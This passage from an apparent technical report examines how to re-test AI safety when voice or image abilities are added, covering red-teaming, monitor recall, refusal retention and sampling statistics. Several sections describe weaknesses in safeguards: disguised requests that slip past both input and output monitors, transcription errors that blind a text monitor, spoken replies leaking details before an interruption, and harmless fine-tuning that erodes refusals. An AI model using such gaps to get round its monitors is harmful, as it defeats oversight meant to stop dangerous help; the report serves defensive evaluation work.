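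The phases had 170 places and OpenAI counts more than 100 people, so some probably took part more than once. Only the last phase gave testers the app that customers would use, so the figure of 100 overstates how many people tested live conversation, where interruptions and timing matter most. OpenAI's account doesn't include the hours spent, the number of attempts or the number of problems found.

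For GPT-Live, OpenAI gave red teamers the models without the outer monitors. They first tested the models before any safety training, then did two more rounds as OpenAI improved the safeguards. This setup is well suited to finding weaknesses in a model's training. The red teamers found that sexual content, emotional reliance and self-harm needed the most work, while the models' handling of voice cloning and impersonation already complied with OpenAI's policy. But the categories OpenAI lists don't include biology or hacking, so the exercise adds little support to the finding that GPT-Live is not capable enough to be rated High. A red team looking for dangerous ability would need a version that rarely refuses and testers who know the subject.

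### Estimating what is still unfound

If testers keep a log, a developer can use it to estimate how much they have missed. The *Good–Turing estimate*, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, relies on how many kinds of problem have turned up exactly once. If there are many of these, there are probably more problems to find, but few are likely to remain once nearly every new report repeats a known problem.

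Suppose testers make 4,000 attempts to get harmful behaviour from a voice model. They succeed 200 times and sort their successes into 30 kinds.

| How often the kind appeared | Number of kinds | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 12 | 12 |
| Twice | 6 | 12 |
| Three times or more | 12 | 176 |

Let *N* be the number of reports and *f*₁ the number of kinds that appeared once. The estimated chance that the next report will be of a new kind is

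*f*₁ / *N* = 12 / 200 = 6%.

If we picked one of the 200 reports at random and treated it as the last to arrive, it would be new only if no other report was of the same kind. That is true of 12 of them.

Dividing by the number of attempts instead gives 12 / 4,000, a 0.3% chance that the next attempt reveals a new problem. At that rate, if a million calls resembled the testers' attempts, about 3,000 of them would run into a problem missing from the log.

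The estimate gives only the likelihood of meeting an unknown problem. A related formula by the statistician Anne Chao gives a rough minimum for the number of unknown kinds, using *f*₂, the number of kinds seen exactly twice: *f*₁² / (2*f*₂) = 144 / 12 = 12. At least a dozen kinds probably remain, but the arithmetic doesn't measure how serious they are. For catastrophic risk, one very rare route could matter more than all 30 kinds in the log.

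Good–Turing also assumes that each report is an independent draw from a fixed mix of problems, which is rarely true in red teaming. Testers who share a successful trick will report it many times, making the search look more complete than it is. Testers told to avoid known problems will make it look less complete. GPT-4o itself also kept changing, so a problem seen once in March might no longer have existed by June.

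The estimate also depends on how the problems are sorted into kinds. If someone decides that the 12 one-off problems are six kinds seen twice each, the estimate drops from 6% to zero without any further testing.

A developer can come closer to meeting the assumptions by freezing the model, defining the kinds of problem in advance and having some testers work alone without sharing results. It can then count testers instead of reports. If 40 people test this way and eight problems are each found by only one of them, one more tester like them should find about 8 / 40, or 0.2, new problems, which is roughly one for every five extra testers.

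Attackers may differ from the testers, though. They choose the methods they expect to work best, they can keep going for months, and some will have skills that nobody on the team had. So a high estimate is a good reason to keep looking, but a low one supports the verdict only against people who search much as the testers did.

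## Checking that safeguards work in the new modality

When a verdict is "capable, but safeguarded", the developer has accepted that the model is capable, so it mainly needs to re-test the safeguards. If adding speech raised the chance that a dangerous answer gets past the safeguards from 1% to 4%, the model would have to lose three-quarters of its ability in speech to offset the increase. A safeguard test should use the version of the model that customers will get, with its refusals and monitors switched on.

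### One request, four layers

Someone who wants help growing a dangerous bacterium could ask a voice model to talk them through it or an image generator for a labelled diagram. Either request may have to get past four safeguards, which work from different information.

| Safeguard | Spoken request | Request for a picture |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | The caller's voice, including tone and background noise | The typed request and any uploaded picture |
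| Input monitor | Often a transcript of what the caller said | The typed request and any uploaded picture |
| Output monitor | The reply, piece by piece, as the model speaks | The finished picture, before the user sees it |
| Account review | Past calls | Past requests, pictures and monitor alerts |

Trained refusal can take the form of a safe alternative. In thinking mode, ChatGPT Images 2.0 often turns a harmful request into a safe picture instead of declining it.

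The input monitor assesses a request before the picture is generated. A prompt such as "Now draw the next step, with the quantities labelled" reveals little about what the picture will show. An ordinary photograph and an ordinary instruction can also be harmful together, and for ChatGPT Images 2.5 OpenAI added a check that analyses the two in combination.

The output monitor is easier to use with pictures than with speech, because the product can hold back a picture until the check is finished. Holding back a whole spoken reply until it had been checked would leave the caller in silence.

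Account review can catch someone who spreads a project over many harmless-looking requests, but only after they have received some help. To detect biological misuse of ChatGPT Images 2.0, OpenAI reviews accounts using both people and automated models with strong biological knowledge. It gives them the image monitor's findings and suspends some accounts that show a pattern of misuse.

### What the image monitors caught

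A monitor's *recall* is the share of violating items that it catches, and its *precision* is the share of its alarms that are correct. A monitor that blocked everything would have perfect recall but very poor precision. OpenAI used a classifier to cut off GPT-4o when its voice strayed from the approved one, and reported 100% recall and 96% precision in English. The classifier therefore caught every meaningful deviation in the test, and about 4% of its alarms were false.

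OpenAI published more detailed recall figures for ChatGPT Images 2.0. A prompt monitor checks each request before image generation starts, and an image monitor checks the result. To test them, OpenAI wrote prompts designed to produce images that break its rules and had an automated grader judge each image ten times. It then determined which of the violating images each monitor would have caught.

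| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violating images | 685 | 464 |
| Caught by the image monitor | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Caught by the prompt monitor | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Caught by either | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Missed by both | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |

The share of all images that were violating and got past both monitors was almost the same in standard mode (0.87%) and thinking mode (0.84%). The monitors' recall was much lower in thinking mode, but that mode also produced far fewer violating images. Recall may have been lower because the model's trained behaviour dealt with the obvious requests and left the monitors with the subtle ones. A developer who compares only the monitors' recall in text and images could therefore misjudge the safety of the whole system.

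Multiplying the miss rates of several layers gives their combined miss rate only if the layers fail independently. In standard mode, the image monitor missed 12.7% of violating images and the prompt monitor missed 22.8%. If these failures were independent, both monitors would have missed 2.9% of the images, or about 20, but both missed 27. The image monitor missed 17% of the images whose prompts the prompt monitor had missed, compared with 11% of the rest.

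The error is small in OpenAI's data and almost disappears in thinking mode (56 expected, 58 observed). It could be much larger if an attacker looks for requests that fool both monitors. Suppose half of all harmful requests are blunt and each monitor misses 2% of them, while the other half are well disguised and each monitor misses 40%. Each monitor then misses 21% overall, and multiplying those rates predicts that 4.4% will get past both. Even if the monitors fail independently within each half, the true figure is 8%, and for someone who sends only disguised requests it is 16%. OpenAI also uses the same safety model to check what goes into the image generator and what comes out, so one blind spot could defeat both checks.

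These figures cover OpenAI's general content rules, on matters such as violence and sexual content, and recall can differ a lot between subjects. In tests of one of the ChatGPT Images 2.5 models, OpenAI blocked 89.1% of sexual prompts and let an unsafe image through for 0.52%. For prompts about violent and nonviolent wrongdoing, it blocked 10.2% and let an unsafe image through for 2.86%. Counting only the prompts that ended in a block or an unsafe image, OpenAI blocked about 99% of the sexual prompts and 78% of the wrongdoing prompts. The 78% probably rests on only a few dozen prompts, but it is a good reason not to assume that 96% recall on general content applies to biology.

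For biological risk, OpenAI built a separate set of 772 images and reported that the monitor's recall and precision were "comparable" to those of its live text monitors. That is the right comparison for the inheritance argument, which holds only if the safeguards work as well as before. But OpenAI doesn't give the figures for either modality, so readers can't tell whether the text monitors catch 99% of dangerous content or 70%. It is also unclear whether the text and image tests were equally hard.

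OpenAI describes the 772 images as falling into the biological risk category. If all of them broke the rules, every alarm would have been correct and precision would automatically have been 100%. The set must therefore have included harmless biology images, or OpenAI must have tested some separately, but it doesn't say how many. It drew the same conclusion for ChatGPT Images 2.5 without giving the size of the test set.

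### Listening through a transcript

A developer can monitor speech by passing a transcript to an existing text monitor, as OpenAI did for GPT-4o. The transcript drops tone, the speaker's apparent age, and sounds such as a scream or a gunshot. Those losses matter for child safety and impersonation, but probably less for biology, where the danger is mostly in the words.

Transcription errors are a bigger worry. GPT-4o processes sound directly, so its input can differ from the transcript its monitor reads. If the transcriber turns the name of a pathogen into two everyday words, the monitor may flag nothing even though the model interprets the name correctly. A developer should look for test items where the transcript is wrong but the model's answer is right.

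*AudioGuard* (Kang, Fang and Li, 2026) compares its own audio monitoring system with general audio models prompted to act as judges. One part of the system checks the sound for gunfire, children's voices and the voices of more than 6,000 public figures, and the other transcribes the speech and checks the text. The first two columns of scores below come from the paper's main speech test, and the delay is for the full comparison.

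| Monitor | Judged the content correctly | Judged the content and the speaker correctly | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| AudioGuard | 93.6% | 83.2% | 1.4 seconds |
| Gemini 3 | 93.4% | 35.7% | 3.2 seconds |
| GPT-Audio | 84.6% | 28.9% | 2.5 seconds |

AudioGuard and Gemini 3 are nearly equal at judging what people said. Almost all of AudioGuard's large lead in the second column comes from recognising who was speaking, which a monitor for dangerous biology seldom needs to do. AudioGuard judges content from a transcript, so this result is fairly good evidence that transcripts can work when the harm is in the words. Kang and colleagues made the test hard for transcript monitors by leaving out unsafe clips that ordinary transcript moderation had flagged. But they designed both the test and AudioGuard, and the test has no biology category.

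They also found a simple way to improve the text monitor. Training it on material that had been through speech synthesis and transcription, including the resulting mistakes, raised its accuracy on the speech test from 90.2% to 93.6%, which removed about a third of its errors. A developer who uses an unmodified text monitor on transcripts should expect to lose some accuracy.

Delay matters because people expect a quick reply. GPT-4o answered in 0.32 seconds on average, so a monitor that takes 1.4 seconds would finish after the model had started talking. At an ordinary speaking pace of 150 words a minute, the caller would hear three words or so before the monitor caught up, and about seven with a three-second monitor. (The delays in the table aren't a fair race, since Kang and colleagues ran AudioGuard on their own hardware and reached the two commercial models over the internet.)

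For GPT-Live, OpenAI checks the conversation as it unfolds. The system can steer a reply, play a spoken safety message, or interrupt or end the call. A caller who hears a few words of a long laboratory protocol before an interruption usually gains little, but one reagent or temperature might be the detail they lacked. A test of a voice monitor should therefore record what the caller heard before the interruption and count an alarm that came too late as a miss.

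### Refusals after further training

Monitors are easier to carry over than refusals, because a developer can give a model a voice without changing the monitor. The model learns refusals in training, and teaching it to handle speech or images usually means training it further, which could change them. GPT-4o's refusals carried over well to audio, but that isn't guaranteed.

In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026) further trained three open audio models on harmless spoken questions, such as when the polio vaccine was developed. They trained only the language model inside each one and left the part that processes sound unchanged. Then they played each model 520 harmful requests and used an automated classifier to count the harmful answers.

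In some runs, the researchers picked the training questions at random. In others, they picked the questions closest to harmful requests in meaning, in sound or in a model's internal representations. Even these questions looked entirely innocent to a person.

| Model | Harmful answers before training | After a random quarter of the questions | After the most damaging quarter tested |
|---|---|---|---|
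| Kimi-Audio | 4.6% | 5.4% | 87.1% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 7.7% | 13.9% | 21.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.2% | 5.2% | 30.1% |

The 87% is the worst result from many combinations, and on a second set of harmful requests the rate for the same version of Kimi-Audio rose only from 14% to 26%. Random questions usually did less damage, but not reliably. A random half of the questions lowered Kimi-Audio's rate on the first set to 2.9%, and a random three-quarters raised it to 32.7%.

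Reasoning ability changed much less. Of the three models given a spoken reasoning test after the training that damaged their safeguards, one lost 5.3 points, one lost 4.0 and one gained 0.7. A developer who re-tested only capability would have noticed little wrong. The models also seem to have kept their ability to recognise harmful requests, because a short written instruction to refuse them cut harmful answers on the first set to between 0% and 0.6%.

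Training on speech didn't always lead to more harmful answers than training on text. Audio Flamingo 3 gave harmful answers to 20.2% of requests after training on one selection of spoken questions and 2.1% after training on their transcripts. Qwen2.5-Omni showed the opposite pattern, with 9.4% after training on speech and 16.4% after training on transcripts.

I wouldn't infer from this that large commercial voice models refuse poorly.

 

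Roh and colleagues studied three small open models that already handled audio, so they were adapting an existing modality rather than adding one. The extra training contained no examples of refusing, whereas a large developer would normally include some and check the result. All the harmful requests came in one synthetic voice. Still, the study shows that harmless training can weaken refusals while leaving ability mostly intact, which is enough reason to test refusals again. Typed requests need retesting too if the new modality shares a network with text, because the same training could weaken refusals there.

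### A matched test

A developer can check all of this by sending the same requests through both modalities:

1. Write harmful requests, and harmless ones on the same subjects, such as questions about food poisoning to set against questions about biological weapons.
2. Put each request to the system in text and in the new modality. For an image generator, ask the text model to explain what the image model is asked to draw.
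3. Use the complete product as it will ship, including search, tools and any model it delegates to.
4. Set the monitors to the same *false-alarm rate*, the share of harmless requests that they flag, and compare recall.
5. Count how often dangerous help reached the user, whichever layer failed.

The fourth step matters because most monitors produce a score, and the developer chooses the threshold for blocking a request. A lower threshold blocks more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. In this invented example, the speech monitor at first looks as good as the text monitor.

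| | Text | Speech, first setting | Speech, matched setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests flagged | 1% | 5% | 1% |
| Harmful requests caught | 95% | 95% | 80% |

At the first setting, the speech monitor matches the text monitor's recall only by interrupting five times as many innocent callers. If they complain and the developer raises the threshold after launch, recall falls to 80% and the original test result no longer applies to the product. The developer should therefore launch with the setting it tested and retest whenever it changes that setting.

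A single accuracy score doesn't show the trade-off between recall and false alarms. On a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless clips, 93.6% accuracy could mean 93.6% recall with a 6.4% false-alarm rate, or 99% recall with an 11.8% false-alarm rate.

Precision is a poor substitute for the false-alarm rate because it depends on how common harmful requests are. According to *Introducing Images 2.6* (OpenAI, 2026), people create 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's products. Suppose one in a million breaks the biology rules, and a monitor has 90% recall and a 0.1% false-alarm rate. Each week it would catch 3,600 of the 4,000 violating images and wrongly flag about 4 million harmless ones, so its precision would be below 0.1%. On a test set split evenly between harmful and harmless images, the same monitor would have a precision of 99.9%. At this scale developers need very low false-alarm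 rates, so they should compare recall at those rates.

Account review needs a separate test because it looks for patterns across many requests. Testers could run accounts that each pursue a dangerous project over several days, some by typing and some by voice or with pictures. The developer would then compare how long each account lasted before it was suspended and how much of the project the tester had finished by then.

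## Choosing which evaluations to re-run

Few developers will repeat a whole assessment for every new modality, so most re-tests will be partial. A developer must then choose which risk areas to cover, which evaluations to use in each area, and which items to take from each evaluation. Statistics helps mainly with choosing items, since even a perfect sample of biology questions doesn't measure hacking risk.

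### The coverage table

OpenAI tracks three risk areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Combining these with three input forms (text, speech and images), three output forms and three ways of deploying the model gives 81 combinations. Most products offer only a few of them. For each combination that users can reach, a *coverage table* lists what the developer will re-run or the reason for re-running nothing.

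The example below is for an imaginary voice model that can work alone or delegate to its parent, a text model that scored below High in every area.

| Risk area | Input | Output | Configuration | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Speech | Speech | Alone | Random sample from each question set |
| Biology and chemistry | Speech and camera | Speech | Alone | All image questions, since the parent has no results on them |
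| Biology and chemistry | Speech | Speech | Delegates | Random sample |
| Cybersecurity | Speech | Speech | Alone | Empty: can't run code |
| Cybersecurity | Speech | Speech | Delegates | Sample of tasks, with spoken instructions and text tools |
| Self-improvement | Speech | Speech | Alone | Empty: weaker than the parent on named tests |
| Self-improvement | Speech | Speech | Delegates | Empty: the parent does the work, and its results apply |
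| Manipulation | Speech | Speech | Alone | New test on people |

Manipulation isn't one of OpenAI's three areas, but a voice may matter more there than anywhere else.

A developer can reasonably leave a cell empty on any of these grounds:

- Users can't reach the combination. Someone should confirm this on the finished product.
- The harm requires something the configuration lacks, such as the ability to run code.
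- A stronger relative fell well short of the threshold on the same kind of task, and the form of the output makes little difference to the harm. The developer should name the tests and give the scores.
- The developer has tested a more capable version of the same set-up, and that version fell well short.

High cost, awkward conversion and a lack of evidence of danger are not good reasons to leave a cell empty. If no suitable test exists, the cell should say "unknown". Each empty cell also needs a condition for reopening it. For example, "can't run code" stops being a reason once the product gains a code tool.

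### Evaluations within a risk area

Many evaluations overlap, so a developer can often drop some of them. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) reports that a few benchmarks can predict a model's scores on the rest. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) describes a tool that makes these predictions and estimates when to trust them.

These methods learn from past scores, but two tests whose scores are correlated in text may not be correlated in speech. For example, the spoken system that Lin and colleagues built around GPT-5 did well on mathematics but failed on long documents. A developer that had dropped the long-document test as redundant would have missed that failure.

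It is safer to start with the evaluations that decide the verdict. Suppose the threshold is 60 on two biology tests, and the parent model scored 52 on laboratory troubleshooting and 15 on planning. The troubleshooting test should come first because an eight-point gain would change the verdict. The developer should then add any evaluation where the new modality seems likely to raise the score. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* similarly recommends making some benchmarks mandatory and running the full set from time to time, partly because nobody knows how quickly a selection becomes outdated.

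### A paired sample

Within an evaluation, the simplest method is to draw items at random. The tester already has the parent's text result on every item, so the sample only has to show how the answers change. For each sampled item *i*, let *t*ᵢ be the text result and *s*ᵢ the speech result, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If *T* is the text score on the full set and *n* is the number of items in the sample, the estimated speech score is

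*T* + (1/*n*) Σ(*s*ᵢ − *t*ᵢ).

This is the full text score plus the average change in the sample. Suppose the parent got 600 of 1,000 items right in text, and the tester re-runs 150 of them in speech.

| | Right in speech | Wrong in speech |
|---|---|---|
| Right in text | 76 | 17 |
| Wrong in text | 8 | 49 |

In speech, the model got 8 items right that it had missed in text and missed 17 that it had got right, a net loss of 9 out of 150, or 6 points. Subtracting 6 points from its text score of 60% on the full set gives an estimated speech score of 54%. The model got 84 of the 150 sampled items (56%) right in speech, but the sample was slightly easier than the full set, and the paired estimate corrects for that.

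Each item's change is +1, 0 or −1, and the changes have a standard deviation of about 0.4. The standard error, or the typical chance error in the estimate, is 0.4/√150, about 3.3 points. A 95% interval runs from roughly 47.5% to 60.5%, so the sample can't rule out that the speech score equals the text score.

Without the text results, the standard error would be 4.1 points, and the tester would need about 225 items to reduce it to 3.3. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this kind of question-by-question comparison between models. If the developer only wants to know how the model would do on these 1,000 items, the error falls from 3.3 to 3.0 points, because the tester has measured 15% of them directly.

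The gain from pairing depends on how closely the two sets of results agree. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) gives the general formula. Weighting the text correction optimally multiplies the variance (the square of the standard error) by 1 − *ρ*², where *ρ* is the correlation between the two results. In the example, *ρ* is 0.66, so the optimal weighting gives a standard error of 3.0 points. The simple version above always applies the full correction, which gives a larger standard error than ignoring the text results when the correlation is below about 0.5. *Sim2Val* (2025) uses the same idea to combine a few costly real-world tests with many cheap ones from another test platform.

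Some of the 25 changed answers may be unrelated to speech, since a model can answer the same typed question differently on a second try. The extra training that added speech may also have changed the model's text answers. The tester can check both possibilities by typing the 150 sampled items into the new model.

Results on questions about the same laboratory scenario also tend to change together, so these questions give less information than the same number of unrelated ones. If the tester re-runs 30 whole scenarios of five questions each, and changes within a scenario have a correlation of 0.2, the standard error rises from 3.3 to about 4.4 points.

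### Making sure the rare items are there

In *stratified sampling*, the tester divides the items into groups and draws a set number from each. OpenAI's biology evaluations cover five stages of creating a threat: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Suppose the 1,000 items are split across the five stages as 400, 300, 150, 100 and 50. A simple random sample of 150 would contain an average of seven or eight items from the smallest stage, but could contain only three.

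The tester could instead draw 30 items from each stage, then weight each stage's average change by its share of the full set. If changes vary equally in every stage, the standard error for the smallest stage falls from about 14 points to 7, and the overall standard error rises from 3.3 to 3.9. This is worthwhile if novices usually fail at the smallest stage.

Testers can also group items by whether the parent got them right in text. Only the items it got wrong can reveal an added ability. In the example, the model got 57 of the sampled items wrong in text but got 8 of those right in speech. At that rate, speech would add about 56 correct answers across all 400 items the parent got wrong. Someone who could choose between typing and talking might therefore get about 656 correct answers, compared with 600 by typing alone, even though speech alone scores only 54%.

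A tester looking for added risk should therefore oversample the parent's failures. The typed repeat matters here too, because if six of the 57 failures also become successes on a second typed attempt, most of the apparent gain is due to chance.

### Small benchmarks built from text results

Researchers have also tried to pick items more cleverly than at random. *Item response theory* (IRT), which comes from educational testing, gives each test taker an ability *θ* and each item a difficulty *b*. In its simplest form, the chance of a right answer is

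1 / (1 + *e*^−(*θ* − *b*)),

which is 50% when ability equals difficulty. Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, fitted a version with several kinds of ability to the results of about 300 language models. They grouped items that demanded similar abilities and kept one item to represent each group. With 100 of the roughly 14,000 questions in MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, they estimated models' full scores to within 2 points on average.

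Later methods change how testers choose the items or predict the full score. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) favours items whose difficulty is close to the model's ability, because those items reveal the most about that ability. *Scales++* (2025) chooses items by their own properties, without needing other models' scores. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) looks for items that predict the overall score but overlap little with each other.

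Small benchmarks whose items were chosen using past results can mislead when the modality changes, because they assume that items models tended to get right or wrong together in text will still follow that pattern. Suppose 50 items represent a test of 1,000, so each counts for 2 points out of 100. Five of them contain long chemical names that a voice model mishears, but none of the items they represent do. The true loss is five items, or half a point, but the small benchmark shows a loss of 10 points. A small benchmark can also miss a gain if a camera helps with many items but not with the ones chosen to represent them.

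Maia Polo and colleagues expected larger errors for models that fail simple questions but answer complicated ones correctly, as a voice model with poor speech recognition might well do. Their method did stay accurate on newer models. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) reports a harder test across 19 benchmarks. It built each prediction method on the weakest half of the models, then used it to predict the scores of the strongest 30%. The table gives the average error, in points, for predictions from 50 items.

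| Method | New models similar to the old | New models stronger than the old |
|---|---|---|
| Plain random sample | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| IRT method from *tinyBenchmarks* | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Regression on the best of 10,000 random subsets | 2.7 | 12.8 |
| Random sample plus corrected predictions | 3.3 | 4.0 |

The regression method was the best of those tested on similar models, but on stronger models it was nearly three times as bad as plain random sampling. The method in the last row predicts each item's result from other models' results, then uses the random sample to correct the average prediction. The paired estimate is similar, but uses the parent's text result as the prediction. Poor predictions make both methods less precise but not systematically wrong.

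Zhang and colleagues studied stronger models rather than new modalities, but in both cases the new results may follow a different pattern from the old ones. The method of selecting items also matters less as the sample grows. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) found that with 500 MMLU items, random sampling separated models as reliably as tinyBenchmarks did. For a re-test of 150 items or more, a random sample seems the better choice.

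### Testing whether items kept their difficulty

An item shows *differential item functioning* (DIF) if test takers of equal ability in two groups have different chances of getting it right. Schools use DIF to find questions that are unfair to some pupils, or that became harder in translation. To study a change of modality, the two groups would be models taking the test in text and models taking it in speech.

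Suppose models get each of two questions right half the time in text. Speech makes the whole test harder, so a typical question with that text score drops to 38%. If one of the two drops to 38% and the other to 12%, only the second shows DIF, because it drops more than the overall increase in difficulty explains.

Translation is a useful comparison. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, gave translated versions of two benchmarks to just over 100 language models. For each language, they used the items with the most stable difficulty to estimate how much harder the whole test had become, then checked whether each remaining item had shifted by more or less than that. On average, 48% of the mathematics items and 32% of the MMLU items showed differential item functioning (DIF) relative to English, and 69% of the MMLU items did in Swahili.

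Small sets of items chosen in one language still ranked models well in another, with correlations to the full ranking of 0.95 for mathematics and 0.88 for MMLU. This supports using such sets for a leaderboard but not for a risk verdict, which depends on whether one model's score is above or below a fixed threshold. If the chosen items lowered every model's score by ten points, the ranking would still be correct, but the verdict could be wrong.

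Speech may affect the difficulty of items more or less than translation into Swahili does. To find out, many voice models would have to answer every item in both text and speech, because one model's results can't establish how hard an item is in general. That would be worthwhile for a benchmark that many developers share, but a developer that needs only one model's score can estimate it from a random sample of items.

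Testers shouldn't automatically delete items that show DIF. *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (2025), a study of 42,180 school test items, found that many of the words linked to DIF belonged to topics the tests were meant to cover. A biology question that becomes harder in speech because of an enzyme's name may still test the knowledge that matters.

### Items that nobody converted

A random sample stays random only if the tester re-runs every item drawn. Testers tend to skip equations, code and sequences, which convert badly. Suppose 700 of 1,000 items convert easily and 300 don't. In text, the parent got 60% of the 700 and 40% of the 300 right, or 54% overall. The tester re-runs only the 700, and the model scores 57% in speech. That is three points lower than the parent's score on the same items, but it looks like an improvement if the tester compares it with the parent's overall 54%.

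The tester can put limits on the missing results by assuming the best and the worst. If *m* is the share of items left out and *s* is the score on the rest, the full score lies between

(1 − *m*)*s* and (1 − *m*)*s* + *m*.

Here that is 40% to 70%. In a test of dangerous ability, the worst case is that the model would have got every missing item right. If the threshold is 60%, the re-test hasn't shown that the model is below it. (In a test of refusals, the worst case is that every missing answer would have been unsafe.)

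The gap between the limits always equals the share of items left out, so leaving out 5% creates a gap of only 5 points. When the share is large, converting a few of the left-out items by hand narrows the gap considerably. Suppose the tester picks 50 of the 300 at random and rewrites them for speech, and the model gets 15 right. The 95% interval for the model's accuracy on the left-out items then has an upper end of about 44%, which lowers the upper limit for the whole test from 70% to 53%.

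If callers would never speak such items aloud, the developer can leave them out of the speech test. It should then record the omission in the coverage table and rely on the text results for those items.

### When a sample isn't enough

OpenAI's scalable evaluations have *indicative thresholds*, scores set in advance that suggest a model may have reached a dangerous level. If a model reaches one, the Safety Advisory Group can ask for further study, which OpenAI calls a *deep dive*. The framework requires running the full set of scalable evaluations on every covered model, so running a sample first would be an earlier step that needs fewer resources.

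A developer could move between the steps by rules like these:

1. Run the sample. Stop if the whole 95% interval is below the indicative threshold by a margin fixed in advance, and no group of items shows a marked gain.
2. Otherwise, run the rest of the items.
3. Start a deep dive if the full score reaches the indicative threshold, or if an expert thinks the individual gains could matter.

The interval in the worked example ran from 47.5% to 60.5%. With a margin of five points, the tester could stop if the indicative threshold were 75%, but would have to run the other 850 items if it were 60%. The interval should include worst-case limits for missing items. Otherwise, a tester could pass the first step by skipping items that are hard to convert.

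The developer has to fix the sample size beforehand, along with the rules. A tester who adds 50 items at a time and stops as soon as the result looks safe will sometimes stop on a result that looks safe only by chance. Some cells should skip the first two steps. For example, spoken quiz questions can't settle whether a live camera helps novices with laboratory work, so the developer needs a deep dive from the start.

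A developer should also sometimes run a deep dive on a release that passed on the sample alone. If it investigates only releases that fail, it won't discover what the sample misses.

### The bridging study

Drug regulators have a formal version of this procedure, a guideline called ICH E5. It covers companies that have tested a medicine in one region and want approval in another, where genetics, diet or medical practice may differ. Regulators in Europe, Japan and the United States agreed on the guideline, and the US Food and Drug Administration included it in *Guidance on Ethnic Factors in the Acceptability of Foreign Clinical Data* (1998). The European Medicines Agency lists a revised version as current in *ICH E5 (R1) Ethnic factors in the acceptability of foreign clinical data*.

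The regulator first checks whether the company has a complete set of data that meets the new region's standards. Once the data pass this check, the regulator considers whether the results apply to the new population. If that is in doubt, the company runs a *bridging study*, a smaller study in the new region. One successful trial is usually enough. If the study fails to confirm that the medicine is safe and effective, the company needs further trials.

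Some medicines need no bridging study. A medicine is less likely to act differently in a new population if it is safe and effective over a wide range of doses, and more likely to if a small change in dose has a large effect. Similarly, a parent model's risk verdict is less likely to change in speech or images if the model is far from the threshold.

The comparison with bridging studies fails in three ways. A bridging study extends data that are already complete, but a text assessment doesn't cover the diagrams a model can now draw. The medicine is the same in both regions, whereas a developer may have trained the model further to give it a voice. The test also changes with the modality.

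Averages are also more informative for medicines than for models, because patients don't seek out the version of a treatment most likely to hurt them, while someone misusing a model will choose whichever modality works best for the task. The guideline suggests about 300 patients for detecting serious side effects that occur in around 1% of people, but a safeguard that failed on 1% of dangerous requests could give a lot of help to people who kept trying.

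Finally, a regulator can ask a drug company for a bridging study and decides whether to approve the medicine, whereas at OpenAI the company's own leadership decides.

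## How much evidence shows that risk is no higher

A developer that has re-run its tests in speech or images has to decide whether the new results are close enough to the old ones. The usual method is to look for a *statistically significant* difference, one that chance would rarely produce. Finding no such difference doesn't show that nothing has changed, because a small test will often miss a real change.

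Trained researchers often treat a non-significant result as evidence of no effect. Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, examined 599 articles from ten journals. They estimated that 76–85% of psychology articles discussing a non-significant result treated it as showing no effect, and that only 4–8% explicitly raised the possibility that the study had missed one. In medicine, *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 reports from the 1990s that investigated or claimed equivalence between treatments. In 67% of them, the claim rested on a non-significant difference, and only 23% used a suitable test with a limit fixed in advance.

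### Three results from OpenAI

OpenAI called GPT-Live-1's fall from 0.88 to 0.82 on real users' prompts about emotional reliance not statistically significant, but it didn't give the number of prompts. Suppose each model answered 100 independent prompts, marked pass or fail. The standard error of the difference is then

√(0.88 × 0.12/100 + 0.82 × 0.18/100) ≈ 0.05,

or 5 points. The 95% interval runs from a drop of about 16 points to a rise of about 4. OpenAI's statement would be correct, but the results would also be compatible with a failure rate that had gone from 12% to 28%.

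If both models answered the same prompts, a paired analysis would probably give a narrower interval. Even without pairing, a six-point fall would become significant at around 270 prompts per model, so the real set was probably smaller than that if the scores are simple pass rates.

For ChatGPT Images 2.5, OpenAI compared the new models with ChatGPT Images 2.0 using *McNemar's test*, a test for paired yes-or-no results. It ignores prompts where both models had the same outcome and checks whether the rest split more unevenly than expected by chance. Among prompts about wrongdoing, 2.45% produced an unsafe image and got past the safeguards with the old model, compared with 3.27% with GPT-Image-2.5-Flare. OpenAI notes that minor regressions like this one are not significant.

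Such a regression would have been hard to detect. The published percentages fit a set of 245 prompts, with six unsafe images from the old model and eight from the new one. The version of McNemar's test that OpenAI used can't reach the usual 5% level unless at least six prompts change outcome in the same direction. OpenAI could therefore have found a significant rise only if the new model had produced at least 12 unsafe images, twice as many as the old one.

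GPT-4o's rate of unsafe answers rose from 5% in text to 7% in audio, an increase of two percentage points, or 40% in relative terms. OpenAI rounded the scores, so the exact rise in its test could have been anywhere from one to three points. If text and audio results aren't compared prompt by prompt, a two-point rise would need about 1,100 prompts in each modality to be statistically significant, and OpenAI doesn't say how many it used. Statistical significance also wouldn't show whether a two-point rise is large enough to matter.

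### Presuming that the new modality is worse

An ordinary significance test starts from the presumption of no difference. Halsey (2025) explains in *Saying 'no' with confidence* that the result can count against that presumption but never in favour of it. To show that risk is no higher, a developer should start from the opposite presumption. Drug companies do this with a *non-inferiority test* to show that a new medicine is not much worse than an existing one.

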